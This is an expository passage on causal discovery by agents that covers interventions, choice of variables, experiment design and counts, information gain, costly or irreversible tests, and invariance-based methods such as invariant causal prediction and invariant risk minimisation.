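Many real actions don't satisfy condition 2, because they influence a variable without taking full control of it. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) distinguishes hard interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value, from soft ones. A soft intervention replaces the factor P(X | direct causes of X) with a different one, which may still depend on those causes.

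Suppose the agent tries to set X in the first example by tossing its own coin, but this works only half the time. In the other half, X follows Z as usual, and the agent can't tell which has happened. If it compares cases by the value of X, it will find Y = 1 in 66% of cases with X = 1 and 34% of cases with X = 0. The confounding is weaker but still there. If the agent instead compares cases by the result of its own coin, it will correctly find that Y = 1 half the time either way, because the coin, unlike X, doesn't depend on Z.

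The same comparison can measure a real effect. Suppose a robot sends randomly chosen operators a reminder to oil their machines. Reminders raise the share of machines that get oil from 50% to 70%, and the share that run all week from 50% to 56%. Dividing the 6-point increase in machines that run all week by the 20-point increase in machines that get oil gives an effect of 30 percentage points. This is the average effect of oil on the machines that were oiled because of the reminder, provided the reminder affected machines only through the oil and never led an operator not to oil.

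Nudges are often easier and safer than full control, and they may be the only option. But an agent needs far more data to detect an effect with a weak nudge. If the reminder had changed the treatment of only 2% of machines, the same effect of oil would have produced a difference of 0.6 percentage points.

### Interventions that disturb something else

An action that affects the outcome by a second route breaks condition 3, and randomising the action doesn't fix this. In the sensor world, switching on the single cell at A doesn't make B fire. But a tool that also switched on several neighbouring cells might create a glider that makes B fire 100 steps later. The scientists could then wrongly conclude that A's firing causes B's, even if they chose the timesteps at random.

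One safeguard is to set X in several different ways. If B responds to the clumsy tool but not to one that changes only the cell at A, then A's firing isn't causing the response. Another safeguard is to reproduce the side effects without changing X, as a dummy pill does. Neither is a complete test, since all the methods might share a side effect the agent doesn't know about.

An agent sometimes can't change one variable alone. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24, so an extra hour of exercise takes an hour from something else. The effect of more exercise therefore isn't well defined until we know what it replaces.

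Two variables can look identical until someone intervenes on one of them. For example, the temperature next to a sensor normally matches the temperature of the surrounding region, so either predicts tomorrow's weather. But heating the air around the sensor would have almost no effect on tomorrow's weather, whereas heating the whole region would have a large one.

An agent in an unknown environment also has to find out which variables its actions affect. Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine a closed box with several dials and an equal number of knobs. To check that a knob acts directly on only one dial, the agent has to see whether anything changes besides that dial and the quantities the dial affects. But to know which quantities the dial affects, the agent needs the causal graph, which it hoped to learn by turning the knobs.

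The agent can make some progress by testing both together. Suppose turning knob 1 moves dials 1 and 2. Either dial 1's quantity affects dial 2's, or the knob acts on both directly. If the first explanation is right, small natural fluctuations in dial 1 should also show up in dial 2 when nobody touches the knobs. Under the second, the dials should fluctuate together only if their quantities have a hidden common cause. The agent can avoid this circularity by comparing complete explanations of the box, although several may fit equally well.

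Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest that the agent start from its actions instead, treating some as elementary and defining the causal structure so that each of these changes only one mechanism. This suits an agent whose basic actions are motor commands, but agents with different motors may then draw different causal graphs of the same environment.

Even a complete set of experiments may leave causal questions open. An abstract on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page describes the philosopher Frederick Eberhardt's example of two causal structures that exhaustive experiments can't tell apart. He concludes that experiments depend on further assumptions about the environment, so they can't be an independent gold standard.

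### Which variables should the agent use?

So far, the agent has known which variables it wants to connect. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows how much depends on that choice. He considers two particles whose positions, P1 and P2, are independent and stay where they are unless someone moves them. Another observer describes the same particles with two different variables:

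C = 2 × P1 + P2, and D = P1 + 2 × P2.

Anyone who knows C and D can work out P1 and P2, so no information is lost. But the two observers disagree about which actions change only one variable. Suppose P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, so C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so the second observer sees both variables change. If the second observer changes C from 7 to 4 and leaves D at 8, the first sees both particles move, one from 2 to 0 and the other from 3 to 4.

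In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends this result to linear causal models in general. The title refers to Goodman's grue, which raises a similar problem. If each observer translates correctly, both will predict the same result for every action, so no experiment can show that either is wrong. Woodward's conditions don't help, because whether an action affects Y only through X depends on which variables the observer has chosen. Eberhardt then asks how far interventions, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help the agent choose between the sets of variables.

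One reply is that some interventions are physically more natural. The particles are in different places, and a device at one of them can move it without affecting the other. Changing C while keeping D fixed requires a coordinated change in both places at once. Spirtes accepts that this may settle the matter for particles but doubts that it does so in many other cases. A country's GDP and its inflation rate don't occupy separate places. When a government passes a law or a doctor prescribes a drug, it is often unclear which single variable, if any, the action changes.

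Simplicity may also help an observer choose between sets of variables. If P1 and P2 have the same spread, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, but neither causes the other. Spirtes argues that they have no common cause either, because C and D restate the positions rather than being effects of them. The first observer has no unexplained correlation, which seems a good reason to prefer P1 and P2. But simplicity doesn't always favor one set of variables. If the two positions follow bell curves with the same spread, their sum and difference are also independent, so an observer who used those would have an equally simple model.

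That tie depends on the positions following a bell curve. Under other distributions, their sum and difference are generally not independent, and the data favour the original variables. Casini, Moneta and Capasso, in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, use this kind of evidence to detect badly chosen variables. Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. LDL causes heart disease, while HDL prevents it in their model, so raising total cholesterol could do harm or good depending on which kind increases.

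Total cholesterol can also mislead a causal search. Suppose HDL causes one disease and LDL causes another, and the two kinds of cholesterol are independent. The diseases are then independent, but they become correlated among people with the same total cholesterol. The PC algorithm would take this as a sign of a collider and conclude that both diseases cause high cholesterol. Casini and colleagues look for the independent sources of variation behind the data. Each disease has its own source, but total cholesterol has none, because it varies only when HDL or LDL does. This shows that it is a mixture, provided the sources aren't normally distributed and the method's other assumptions hold.

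An agent that can intervene can test its categories more directly. If two ways of raising total cholesterol by the same amount have different effects on the heart, and side effects don't explain the difference, then "total cholesterol" is too coarse and the agent should split it. The agent can also combine detailed states that always have the same consequences. A study by Chalupka, Eberhardt and colleagues grouped detailed records of Pacific winds and sea temperatures in this way. Without information about past occurrences of El Niño and La Niña, the method identified them as distinct states. Grouping the sea temperatures by similarity alone did not.

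In *The problem of variable choice* (2016), Woodward defends the broader idea that some variables are better than others. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong makes the standard depend on the question. On this account, an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. Total cholesterol might then be a good variable for predicting a laboratory reading, even though it is a bad one for predicting heart disease.

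An agent can still have evidence for preferring one set of variables, even though these replies don't give every environment a single correct set. Suppose the second particle starts to drift. An observer who uses positions has to change one equation, while an observer who uses their sum and difference has to change two. If a current carried both particles along at the same speed, the first observer would have to change two equations and the second would have to change only the one for the sum. The agent can therefore learn which variables suit its environment by seeing which parts of its model change together and which stay the same.

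## Choosing which experiments to run and when to stop

Once an agent has chosen its variables, it must decide which ones to set, in what order and how many times. Experiments take time and some do damage, so the agent needs to know how few are enough.

### How many experiments are enough

An agent can determine the causal relations among N variables with N − 1 experiments, for any N above two, if each experiment randomises a single variable and records all of them. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) proved this in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*. For ten genes whose activity can be low, medium or high, nine experiments are enough. The more obvious method, which is to take each pair of genes in turn and vary one while holding everything else fixed, could require 295,245 experiments, because there are 45 pairs and 3^8 ways to fix the other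 eight genes.

So few experiments are enough because the agent learns from each experiment which variables respond to the randomised variable, and also collects data on the variables left alone. It can use independence tests on that data to find which pairs are directly linked, though often not the direction of the link.

Suppose Z causes both X and Y, and Y also causes X. Every pair has a direct link, so observation alone can't reveal any of the directions. When the agent randomises X, neither Y nor Z responds, but Y and Z remain linked. When it randomises Y, X responds and Z doesn't, but X and Z remain linked. Z is linked to both X and Y but responds to neither, so Z must cause both. Y must affect X directly, because Y doesn't affect Z and so can't act through it. The agent doesn't need to randomise Z, because randomising X and Y has already tested both of Z's links.

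With luck, the agent needs only one experiment. If X causes Y and Z, and Y and Z have no direct link, randomising X first reveals the whole structure. But in the worst case, any method that randomises one variable at a time needs at least N − 1 experiments for N variables, even if it uses earlier results to choose each one. Suppose A and B are directly linked and both affect every other variable. After randomising each of the other N − 2 variables, the agent still can't tell whether A affects B or B affects A.

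Randomising several variables at once reduces the number of experiments much further. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) showed in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that log₂(N) + 1 experiments, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough for N variables. If the agent randomises only one variable in a pair, it learns whether that variable affects the other. If it randomises neither, it learns whether they are linked, and if it randomises both, it learns nothing about the pair. For every pair, it needs to test one direction and then either check for a link or test the opposite direction.

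An agent can use binary labels to plan experiments so that, for any two variables, at least one experiment randomises one and not the other. For example, it can label eight variables from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. This works because any two labels differ in at least one digit. The agent randomises variable 111 every time, which hides whatever normally affects that variable, so it needs a fourth round in which it only observes. With seven variables, it can leave out the label 111, and three experiments are enough.

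If the agent can randomise at most k of the N variables in each experiment, and k is less than N/2, it needs (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k) experiments in the worst case. The table gives some examples.

| Variables | One at a time | Up to 8 at once | Any number at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 19 | 7 |
| 256 | 255 | 79 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 319 | 11 |

These counts assume no hidden common causes, no selection bias and no feedback. They also assume that every independence test gives the right answer, which is why Eberhardt and colleagues call them "combinatorial rather than statistical".

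Hidden causes make independence tests less useful for finding direct links. Suppose X affects Y, Y affects Z, and something hidden affects both Y and Z. Randomising X shows that Y and Z both respond, but not whether X affects Z directly. If the agent randomises Y next, it finds X and Z independent, which rules out a direct effect. If it randomises Z instead, it needs a third experiment. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that with hidden causes, N single-variable experiments always suffice, as do 2 log₂(N) experiments that randomise several variables at once. An agent would need 2 log₂(N) experiments to run each one in the binary scheme and its mirror image, which tests every pair in both directions.

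Worst cases may also be rare. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) considers an agent that intervenes on randomly chosen single variables in systems that may have hidden causes. It assumes that each intervention detectably shifts everything downstream. As the number of variables grows, the expected share of links the agent gets backwards shrinks towards zero in densely linked random systems. In sparse ones, that share need not shrink, but it varies less from one system to the next.

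An agent often needs to learn only some of the links, such as those that affect its goal. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*, found that this can save fewer experiments than one would hope. In some systems a single experiment would settle all the links of interest, but an agent that doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one. In the worst case, it can do no better than choose a set of variables that includes at least one end of every link it cares about, and set each variable in turn.

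### Expected information gain

Some experiments are much more informative than others, which a simple count ignores. For example, an agent might assign equal probability to three graphs that observation can't tell apart: X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z. The table shows which variables would respond if the agent set X, Y or Z.

| True graph | Set X | Set Y | Set Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Y and Z | Z | None |
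| X ← Y → Z | None | X and Z | None |
| X ← Y ← Z | None | X | X and Y |

Three equally likely possibilities amount to log₂(3), or 1.58, bits of uncertainty. Setting Y gives a different result under each graph, so it removes all 1.58 bits. Setting X settles the matter only if the first graph is true, which has a probability of one third. Otherwise two graphs remain, with one bit of uncertainty between them. The expected information gain is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it:

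1.58 − (1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1) = 0.92 bits.

Setting Z also gives 0.92 bits, so the agent should set Y.

That conclusion assumes the three experiments cost the same. Suppose setting X or Z costs 1 unit and setting Y costs 2. An agent that sets X, and then sets Z only if nothing responds, will spend 1 + 2/3 = 1.67 units on average. An agent that considered only how much it would learn from the next experiment would set Y and spend 2 units.

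With many variables, there are far too many graphs to do this calculation exactly. Murphy and, separately, Tong and Koller developed methods of this kind. Eberhardt and colleagues note that these methods rely on approximations or consider only the next experiment. Researchers usually compare such methods with choosing experiments at random, which is easy to beat, but the N − 1 bound is a better standard.

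### Noise and repetition

The figure of 1.58 bits assumes that the agent can tell from a single trial whether a variable responded. Suppose that X, Y and Z are each 0 or 1, and that a variable matches the value the agent gives Y 60% of the time if it depends on Y and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Setting Y once then yields about 0.013 bits, and the agent needs about 260 trials to have a 90% chance of detecting the response with a test at the 5% level. Halving the gap between the match rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of trials, so the agent needs about 1,050 if the match rate is 55% and about 26,000 if it is 51%.

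In a noisy environment, the total number of trials therefore matters more than the number of different experiments. Choo and Shiragur point out that theorems about ideal interventions assume the agent can take as many samples as it wants, and that an agent with limited samples may get the direction of some causal links wrong.

The agent also has to avoid stopping just because chance results happen to look significant. If it splits a series of trials into ten blocks, tests at the 5% level after each block and stops at the first significant result, it will find a pattern that isn't there about 19% of the time. To avoid this, it can either fix the number of trials in advance or keep a running score in bits. Before each trial, it records what the new hypothesis and the null model each predict. The score is how many fewer bits the new hypothesis needs than the null model to encode the outcomes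 so far. If the null model is true, the chance that this score ever reaches 4.3 bits is at most 5%, however often the agent checks it.

### Rewarding an agent for finding its model's errors

An agent can look for useful experiments without listing every possible causal graph. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) rewarded an agent for reaching situations that would expose mistakes in its causal model. In their two opening examples, the best-fitting model depends on the policy used to collect the data.

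The first example is like a room with two exits. The exits lead to identical-looking corridors, one ending at a red door and the other at a blue door. If the agent takes the exit to the red door with probability p, the best prediction from the corridor alone is "red with probability p". An agent that always takes that exit will learn that corridors lead to red doors, and more data from the same policy won't correct this. This happens because the model uses only the current step. A model that included the agent's choice of exit would predict the door perfectly.

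In the other example, a model has to predict a reward from two features. The agent can get the reward in two places. One is a single step away, and to reach the other, the agent has to choose the same action, say, eleven times in a row. The first feature is present in both places but randomly absent, say, 10% of the time. The second is always present in the nearby place and never in the distant one. A random policy reaches the distant place in only about one episode in a thousand, so the best linear model of its data gives the first feature a weight of about 0.01 and relies almost entirely on the second. That model predicts almost no reward in the distant place. If the agent went there in half of its episodes, the first feature's weight would rise to 0.91.

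Volodin and colleagues therefore define the right causal graph G as the one whose worst prediction error, over all policies π, is smallest:

G* = argmin over G of (max over π of L_π(G)),

where L_π(G) is the average squared error of G's predictions when the agent follows π. By this standard, the flickering feature is better. Relying on it gives an error of at most 0.1, while relying on the other gives an error of 1 for an agent that always goes to the distant place.

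This definition favors predictions that hold under every policy available to the agent, but these predictions don't always identify causes. An agent that could never silence a rooster or move out of earshot could keep the rooster's crow in its model of the sunrise. The definition can also be too cautious. In the corridor example, it assigns probability one half to each door, even if the agent has no reason ever to use one of the exits.

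The researchers tested three ways to reward the agent:

- **Edge:** If the model includes a positive effect of one feature on another, the agent earns a reward for making the supposed cause high and the supposed effect low.
- **Node:** The agent earns a reward for giving one feature a chosen value while changing little else.
- **Loss:** The agent earns a reward whenever the model predicts badly.

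After each round, the model was refitted to the new and old data together. The test environment was a small grid where the agent's health fell at every step and food restored it. Keys opened chests, which gave a reward. In two of the layouts, the agent usually picked up a key before it reached the food, and false sightings of food made the food signal unreliable. The model therefore wrongly learned that holding a key helps restore health. To find the error, the agent had to use its key on a chest and then eat without holding a key.

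In these two difficult layouts, policies that acted at random or sought the ordinary reward hardly ever led to the correct graph, while policies that sought an intervention reward led to it more often. The random and ordinary-reward policies did lead to the correct graph when the layout changed at random between episodes, since this broke the link between keys and food without any deliberate experiment. In the one difficult layout where the researchers compared all three intervention rewards, Loss did best, because Edge and Node first had to pick the right link or feature to test. The researchers had measured "changing little else" by the averages and variances of the features, and one version of Node failed because the agent found a new way to keep these unchanged.

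An agent that chooses experiments by loss could keep returning to errors it can't remove and learn nothing, a weakness these tests didn't show. In the corridor example, a model that predicts each door with probability one half has the same error whatever the agent does. Choosing by expected information gain avoids this, because an agent expects to learn nothing from an observation when all its hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the outcomes.

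### Experimenting on a fixed budget

Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio (2025), in *DODO*, describe a simpler agent that has a fixed number of trials. It works in four phases:

1. **Observe.** The agent watches all N variables for K trials and records the average of each.
2. **Intervene.** It sets each variable in turn, for K trials each, to twice the largest average it has seen (ignoring signs).
3. **Detect.** It adds a link from X to Y if setting X changed the average of Y, with a p-value below 0.001.
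4. **Prune.** For each variable with several apparent causes, it checks whether each cause still correlates with the variable once it has controlled for the others. If not, it treats the effect as indirect and removes the link.

With N variables, a budget of B trials allows K = B/(N + 1) trials per phase or intervention, rounded down. For 20 variables, K is 47 with a budget of 1,000 trials and only 4 with a budget of 100.

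The researchers tested DODO on simulated linear systems of 5, 10 and 20 variables, with 900 runs for each combination of size, density, noise and budget. In the hardest setting, its F1 score was nearly perfect. PC stayed at about 0.3, and NOTEARS, which finds a well-fitting graph by continuous optimisation, levelled off at about 0.7. Both had the same number of trials as DODO but used only observational data. DODO lost its advantage when the budget was very small, mainly because pruning needs more data than detection. It could still detect large effects but couldn't tell direct ones from indirect ones.

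DODO gives every variable the same number of trials, so its results show the value of intervening but not of choosing interventions well. Gregorini and colleagues suggest that an agent with few trials should concentrate on fewer variables. In principle, it could instead randomise several variables at once. Twenty variables need only five such experiments, so 1,000 trials would allow 200 per experiment. DODO also sets variables to extreme values, which suits linear systems, where the response is proportional to the change. In other environments, extreme values might trigger effects that never occur in the normal range.

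DODO receives the value of every variable directly, but many agents see only images. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to read variables such as the tilt of a domino from pictures. Its readings can be off in scale or distorted, so it sets each variable to known values, compares these with its readings and learns a correction. It then uses independence tests to find links between variables, and repeatedly intervenes on the variable with the most links whose direction is still unknown.

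In a controlled test with dominoes, the system recovered the true graph with 1,800 extra records from interventions, but with either 1,800 or 3,600 extra observations, it left six links without a direction. Choosing intervention targets by the number of undirected links needed no fewer records than setting each variable in turn. Across eight tasks, the system made no errors in two of the graphs and four to nine in each of the others. The researchers helped it by specifying which variables to look for and supplying their values for the training images.

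### When testing looks too costly

An agent should stop experimenting when it expects the next result to be worth less than it costs. For a single decisive test of a belief, the test is worth running if, roughly,

chance that the belief is false × gain per use from knowing this × number of future uses > cost of the test.

An agent that experiments optimally can still keep a false belief forever. Michael Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) showed this for a seller who can choose between a few prices and doesn't know how demand responds to them. The seller may settle on the wrong price and never find out.

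An agent can follow the best policy for experimenting and still abandon the better action. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a familiar action that succeeds half the time and a new one that succeeds either 80% or 20% of the time, with both rates equally likely. If it values a success in the next round at 90% of a success now, its best policy is to try the new action and give it up permanently once failures outnumber successes by two. If the new action is better, the agent will still abandon it one time in 16. A more patient agent, which values the next round at 99%, will wait until failures lead by three, and its chance of making this mistake is one in 64. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* notes that "we cannot learn the consequences of things we do not do", and an agent that has returned to the familiar action gets no more evidence about the new one.

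In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) use the same reasoning to explain which superstitions last. Under the Code of Hammurabi, a person accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house. If the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law seems to rest on a belief that the river drowns the guilty more often than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the lawmakers didn't use a simpler superstition, such as that lightning strikes criminals.

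*Superstition and Rational Learning* assumes that people grow up with such a belief but are patient and willing to test it. Young people would soon test the belief that lightning strikes criminals by committing a few crimes, and most would discover that it is false. With the river, young criminals learn that crime isn't worth the risk, because their accusers tell the truth and many of the accused drown, so crime becomes rare. The false belief is about what happens to people who accuse the innocent, and only an accuser can test it. Accusers have little reason to do so, because they believe a false accusation would probably get them killed, and they would have few later chances to use what they learned.

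Under the rule above, the lightning belief has many future uses, while the river belief has few. The argument would be weaker for people who commit crimes and then accuse others, since they would have more chances to use what they learned. Fudenberg and Levine also accept that people may experiment for other reasons. They conclude more firmly that false beliefs about situations that arise only after someone else has departed from normal behaviour should last longer than those that people can test by changing their own behaviour.

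### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

An agent may also do well to act on a weak association without testing it. Inside Science describes models that the biologists Foster and Kokko published in 2009, which treat superstition as a good wager. A mouse that hears a rustle in the grass bets that it is a cat. If p is the probability that a rustle means a cat, b is the benefit of hiding when there is one, and c is the cost of hiding, the mouse should hide when

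p × b > c.

If b is 100 times c, the mouse should hide whenever p is above 1%, even though up to 99 in 100 of its responses will be false alarms.

Natural selection can favour responding to one event as if it predicted another, even when the two are never connected. Suppose rustles in the grass mean a cat 5% of the time, wind in the trees never does, and the two sounds are equally common. A mouse that can't tell them apart faces a 2.5% chance of a cat each time it hears one, so it should hide from both. Foster and Kokko conclude that behaviour that is or looks superstitious is inevitable in all organisms.

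An agent can act on an association without believing it, though. The mouse could estimate p correctly at 2.5% and still hide. An artificial agent can store its probabilities separately from the thresholds at which it acts, so it doesn't need to exaggerate p just because misses do a lot of harm. Animals may be able to do something similar. In 1977 Peter Killeen reported that pigeons could judge about as well as humans whether a result came from their own action or from chance. But a mouse that always hides may never see what made the noise, which can keep it from improving its estimate.

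### When an agent's own actions protect its beliefs

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that learns causes only from its own interventions. The agent assigns probabilities to causal models and chooses the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected future benefit, including the benefit of what it might learn. It then uses the result to update its probabilities by Bayes' theorem. If the result is impossible under every model it considered, it switches to fallback beliefs.

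An agent is in a steady state if its best action, given its beliefs, produces only results that leave those beliefs unchanged. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that otherwise the sun won't rise. The sun rises every day, as expected, so the tribe never learns that it would have risen anyway. They contrast this with a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras, expecting the number of snakes to fall. Acting on this false belief exposed it, because people began to breed cobras for the money, some escaped, and the number rose.

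When results involve no chance and the true model is among those the agent considers, the agent always reaches a steady state, though its beliefs may still be wrong. When chance is involved, it may never settle. In one example, the agent is sure that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. Whichever action the agent uses, the results gradually convince it that the other is better, so it switches back and forth forever.

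The tribe never tests the ritual because it assigns probability 1 to its belief that the ritual makes the sun rise. Suppose that a sunrise is worth 10, the ritual takes effort worth 1, and the tribe values each day at 99.9% of the day before. If skipping the ritual would lose only one sunrise, the tribe should try it as soon as it thinks there is about a 0.9% chance that the ritual is useless, because the test risks one bad day and could save the effort of every future ritual.

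An agent might also suspect that its list of models is incomplete. Halpern and colleagues extend their model by giving each action a probability of producing a result the agent can't foresee, and they assign a value to such results. This makes the agent more willing to explore, but mostly when its familiar options are poor, so a tribe that is satisfied with how its mornings go would still have little reason to skip the ritual.

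### Experiments that the agent can't undo

The tribe's calculation changes if it fears that one missed ritual would anger its god forever. Skipping the ritual would then risk every future sunrise, so the tribe should skip it only if it thinks there is at least a 90% chance that the ritual is useless. More patience doesn't help, because it raises the value of what the tribe could lose as much as the value of what it could save.

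Even a small risk of permanent damage matters when effects are noisy, because the risk adds up over the many trials needed to detect them. If each trial has a 1% chance of wrecking a machine, one trial may be acceptable, but an agent that needs 260 trials has a 93% chance of wrecking the machine before it finishes. The agent should consider the total risk of the series before starting it. The bounds on the number of experiments don't account for this risk because they assume that every experiment begins with the same system in working order.

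An irreversible experiment can also destroy the thing the agent wants to study. The scientists in the sensor world could build an eater on the diagonal between A and B. An eater is a small arrangement of cells that absorbs gliders and survives. If A then fired 50 times and B never followed, they could be fairly sure that the eater had blocked something travelling between the sensors, because at the old rate of one in ten, B would miss all 50 times only 0.5% of the time. But if they couldn't remove the eater, they would have ended the A-B pattern permanently.

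Before taking such a step, an agent should run all the easier, reversible tests that could answer the same question. It could also wait if new observations might provide the answer, because it can still run the experiment later but can't undo it. If the agent has a copy of the environment, it can run the damaging experiment there, and if it can restart the environment, it can run the experiment and then restart. The scientists might, for instance, build their eater between another pair of sensors that show the same pattern, and leave A and B as they are.

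## Testing a model under changed conditions

An agent that can't run experiments can still learn from changes it didn't make. Suppose the grill's owner installs a better igniter, which works nine times in ten instead of half the time. The meat still cooks on 90% of evenings with a flame and 20% of evenings without one, because the new igniter doesn't change how a flame cooks meat. But the chance that the gas is on when there is no flame falls from 35% to 16%. A relation is invariant if it stays the same when other parts of the environment change. The relation between an effect and its full set of direct causes tends to be invariant even when other correlations are not.

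### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method for finding the direct causes of a target quantity Y. The agent needs records from at least two settings, or sets of conditions. It doesn't have to know what differs between them, but it must assume that no difference alters how Y depends on its direct causes. It then proceeds as follows:

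1. List every subset of the candidate predictors, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether it predicts Y in the same way in every setting. For linear relations, this means the same coefficients and the same spread of errors.
3. Discard the subsets that fail.
4. Name as causes only the predictors that belong to every remaining subset.

For example, let Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise, so that X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. In setting 1, X1 and both noise terms have a variance of 1. In setting 2, the variance of the noise in X2 rises to 4, perhaps because a sensor is wearing out. In setting 3, that variance is back to 1, but X1 has a variance of 4. The table shows the best linear prediction of Y from each subset of X1 and X2.

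| Predictors | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 |
| X1 | Slope 1 | Slope 1 | Slope 1 |
| X2 | Slope 0.67 | Slope 0.33 | Slope 0.83 |
| X1 and X2 | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5 | Slopes 0.8 and 0.2 | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5 |

The slope on X2 is the variance of Y divided by the variance of X2, so it falls from 2/3 to 2/6 when the sensor gets noisier. The slope on X1 doesn't change. An agent with only settings 1 and 2 would therefore discard both subsets that contain X2. But Y has the same average and variance in those two settings, so both the empty subset and {X1} pass. They have no predictor in common, so the method identifies no causes.

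Setting 3 solves this because the variance of Y rises to 5, so the empty subset fails. Settings 1 and 3 alone would have been enough, since only {X1} and {X1, X2} pass in both, and X1 is the only predictor they share. To identify a cause by this method, the agent needs a change that reaches Y through that cause. A change in an effect of Y can only help rule that effect out.

### Why the method often names nothing

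If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the method will name a false cause at most 5% of the time. The set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, and if it passes, every predictor the method names must belong to it. This guarantee depends only on that one test, so the agent doesn't need to correct for the number of subsets, even though 20 predictors have more than a million.

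In exchange for this guarantee, the method often misses real causes. If there is only one setting, no relation can change between settings, so the empty subset passes and the method identifies no causes. The method can also miss causes that someone has changed directly. Peters and colleagues describe a system in which X and Z both raise Y, but X also lowers Z by just enough that its two effects on Y cancel. If X is held at zero in one setting and Z is held at zero in another, Y can still have the same distribution in both as it has in a third setting where nothing is changed. The empty subset then passes, and the method misses both causes.

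The PC algorithm would go wrong in such a case because it assumes that effects don't cancel. Invariant causal prediction doesn't assume this, and cancellation only stops it from identifying a cause. An agent that uses it should therefore take an empty list of causes to mean that none has been established, not that none exists. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026), which applies the method to language models' answers, likewise describes it as conservative by design.

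The settings can come from changes not aimed at Y or its causes. In data from gene-knockout experiments, Peters and colleagues looked at a gene whose activity varied more when researchers had disabled other genes. This ruled out the empty subset. The difference was no longer significant after they accounted for a second gene's activity, so the subset containing only the second gene passed. The method would identify the second gene as a cause unless some subset without it also passed.

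An agent with one long record can create settings by splitting it, but it must split on something that Y doesn't affect, such as an earlier event. If it instead split the records from setting 1 by whether X2, which Y does affect, was above or below zero, then among cases where X1 is zero, Y would average +0.56 in the first group and −0.56 in the second. X1 would fail the test even though it is the true cause, because splitting on X2 sorts the cases partly by their value of Y.

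If a hidden cause affects both X and Y, the slope of Y on X mixes its effect with that of X. Peters and colleagues suggest searching for an effect size γ such that Y − γX has the same distribution in every setting. At the true γ, only the hidden cause and the noise are left, and their distribution stays the same across settings as long as the setting is unrelated to them. The setting plays the same role as the robot's random reminders to oil machines, which revealed the effect of oil without full control over the oiling.

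### What invariance identifies

The table also shows that invariance alone doesn't identify the causes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that when the settings are varied enough, a subset is invariant exactly when it contains every direct cause of Y and none of Y's effects, direct or indirect. A third predictor that Y doesn't affect could be added to X1 without breaking the invariance, even if it were unrelated to Y. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant subset, but usually not the only one.

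Patel separates two requirements that earlier work often combined as "sufficiently diverse" settings. The settings must expose any subset that includes an effect of Y, as setting 2 does for {X1, X2}, and any subset that leaves out a cause, as setting 3 does for the empty subset. Settings can meet one requirement without meeting the other, so an agent with many settings may still lack a setting it needs.

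The guarantee against false causes holds only if the test is valid, and some tests aren't. Patel studied tests that make no assumption about the shape of the relation, which an agent needs if it can't assume that effects are linear. Two natural designs wrongly rejected invariant subsets 49% and 100% of the time, when the target was 5%. The design Patel chose instead came closer to 5% but still rejected them too often.

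### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of variables, which an agent that sees only images doesn't have. No subset of pixels causes a picture to show a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, proposed that a neural network should learn its own features, chosen so that a single prediction rule based on them is the best possible in every training setting. Finding such features exactly is very hard, so the practical version minimises

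the sum over settings of [prediction error + λ × (rate at which the error changes when all predictions are scaled up)²].

The second term is zero in a setting if making every prediction there slightly stronger or weaker wouldn't improve them. The number λ determines how much this term counts compared with accuracy.

The best-known test used pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but the researchers gave 25% of the pictures the wrong label. They then coloured the pictures so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training setting, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way, to minimise total error, relied on colour and was right 87% of the time in training but 17% in the test. A model trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 71% in training and 67% in the test, close to the 75% that a perfect reader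 of digits would get.

The same paper proved that, for linear features, the method finds a relation that holds in all settings if its training settings are numerous and varied enough. The researchers hoped to extend this result to nonlinear features but couldn't prove it.

### Proofs and benchmarks against it

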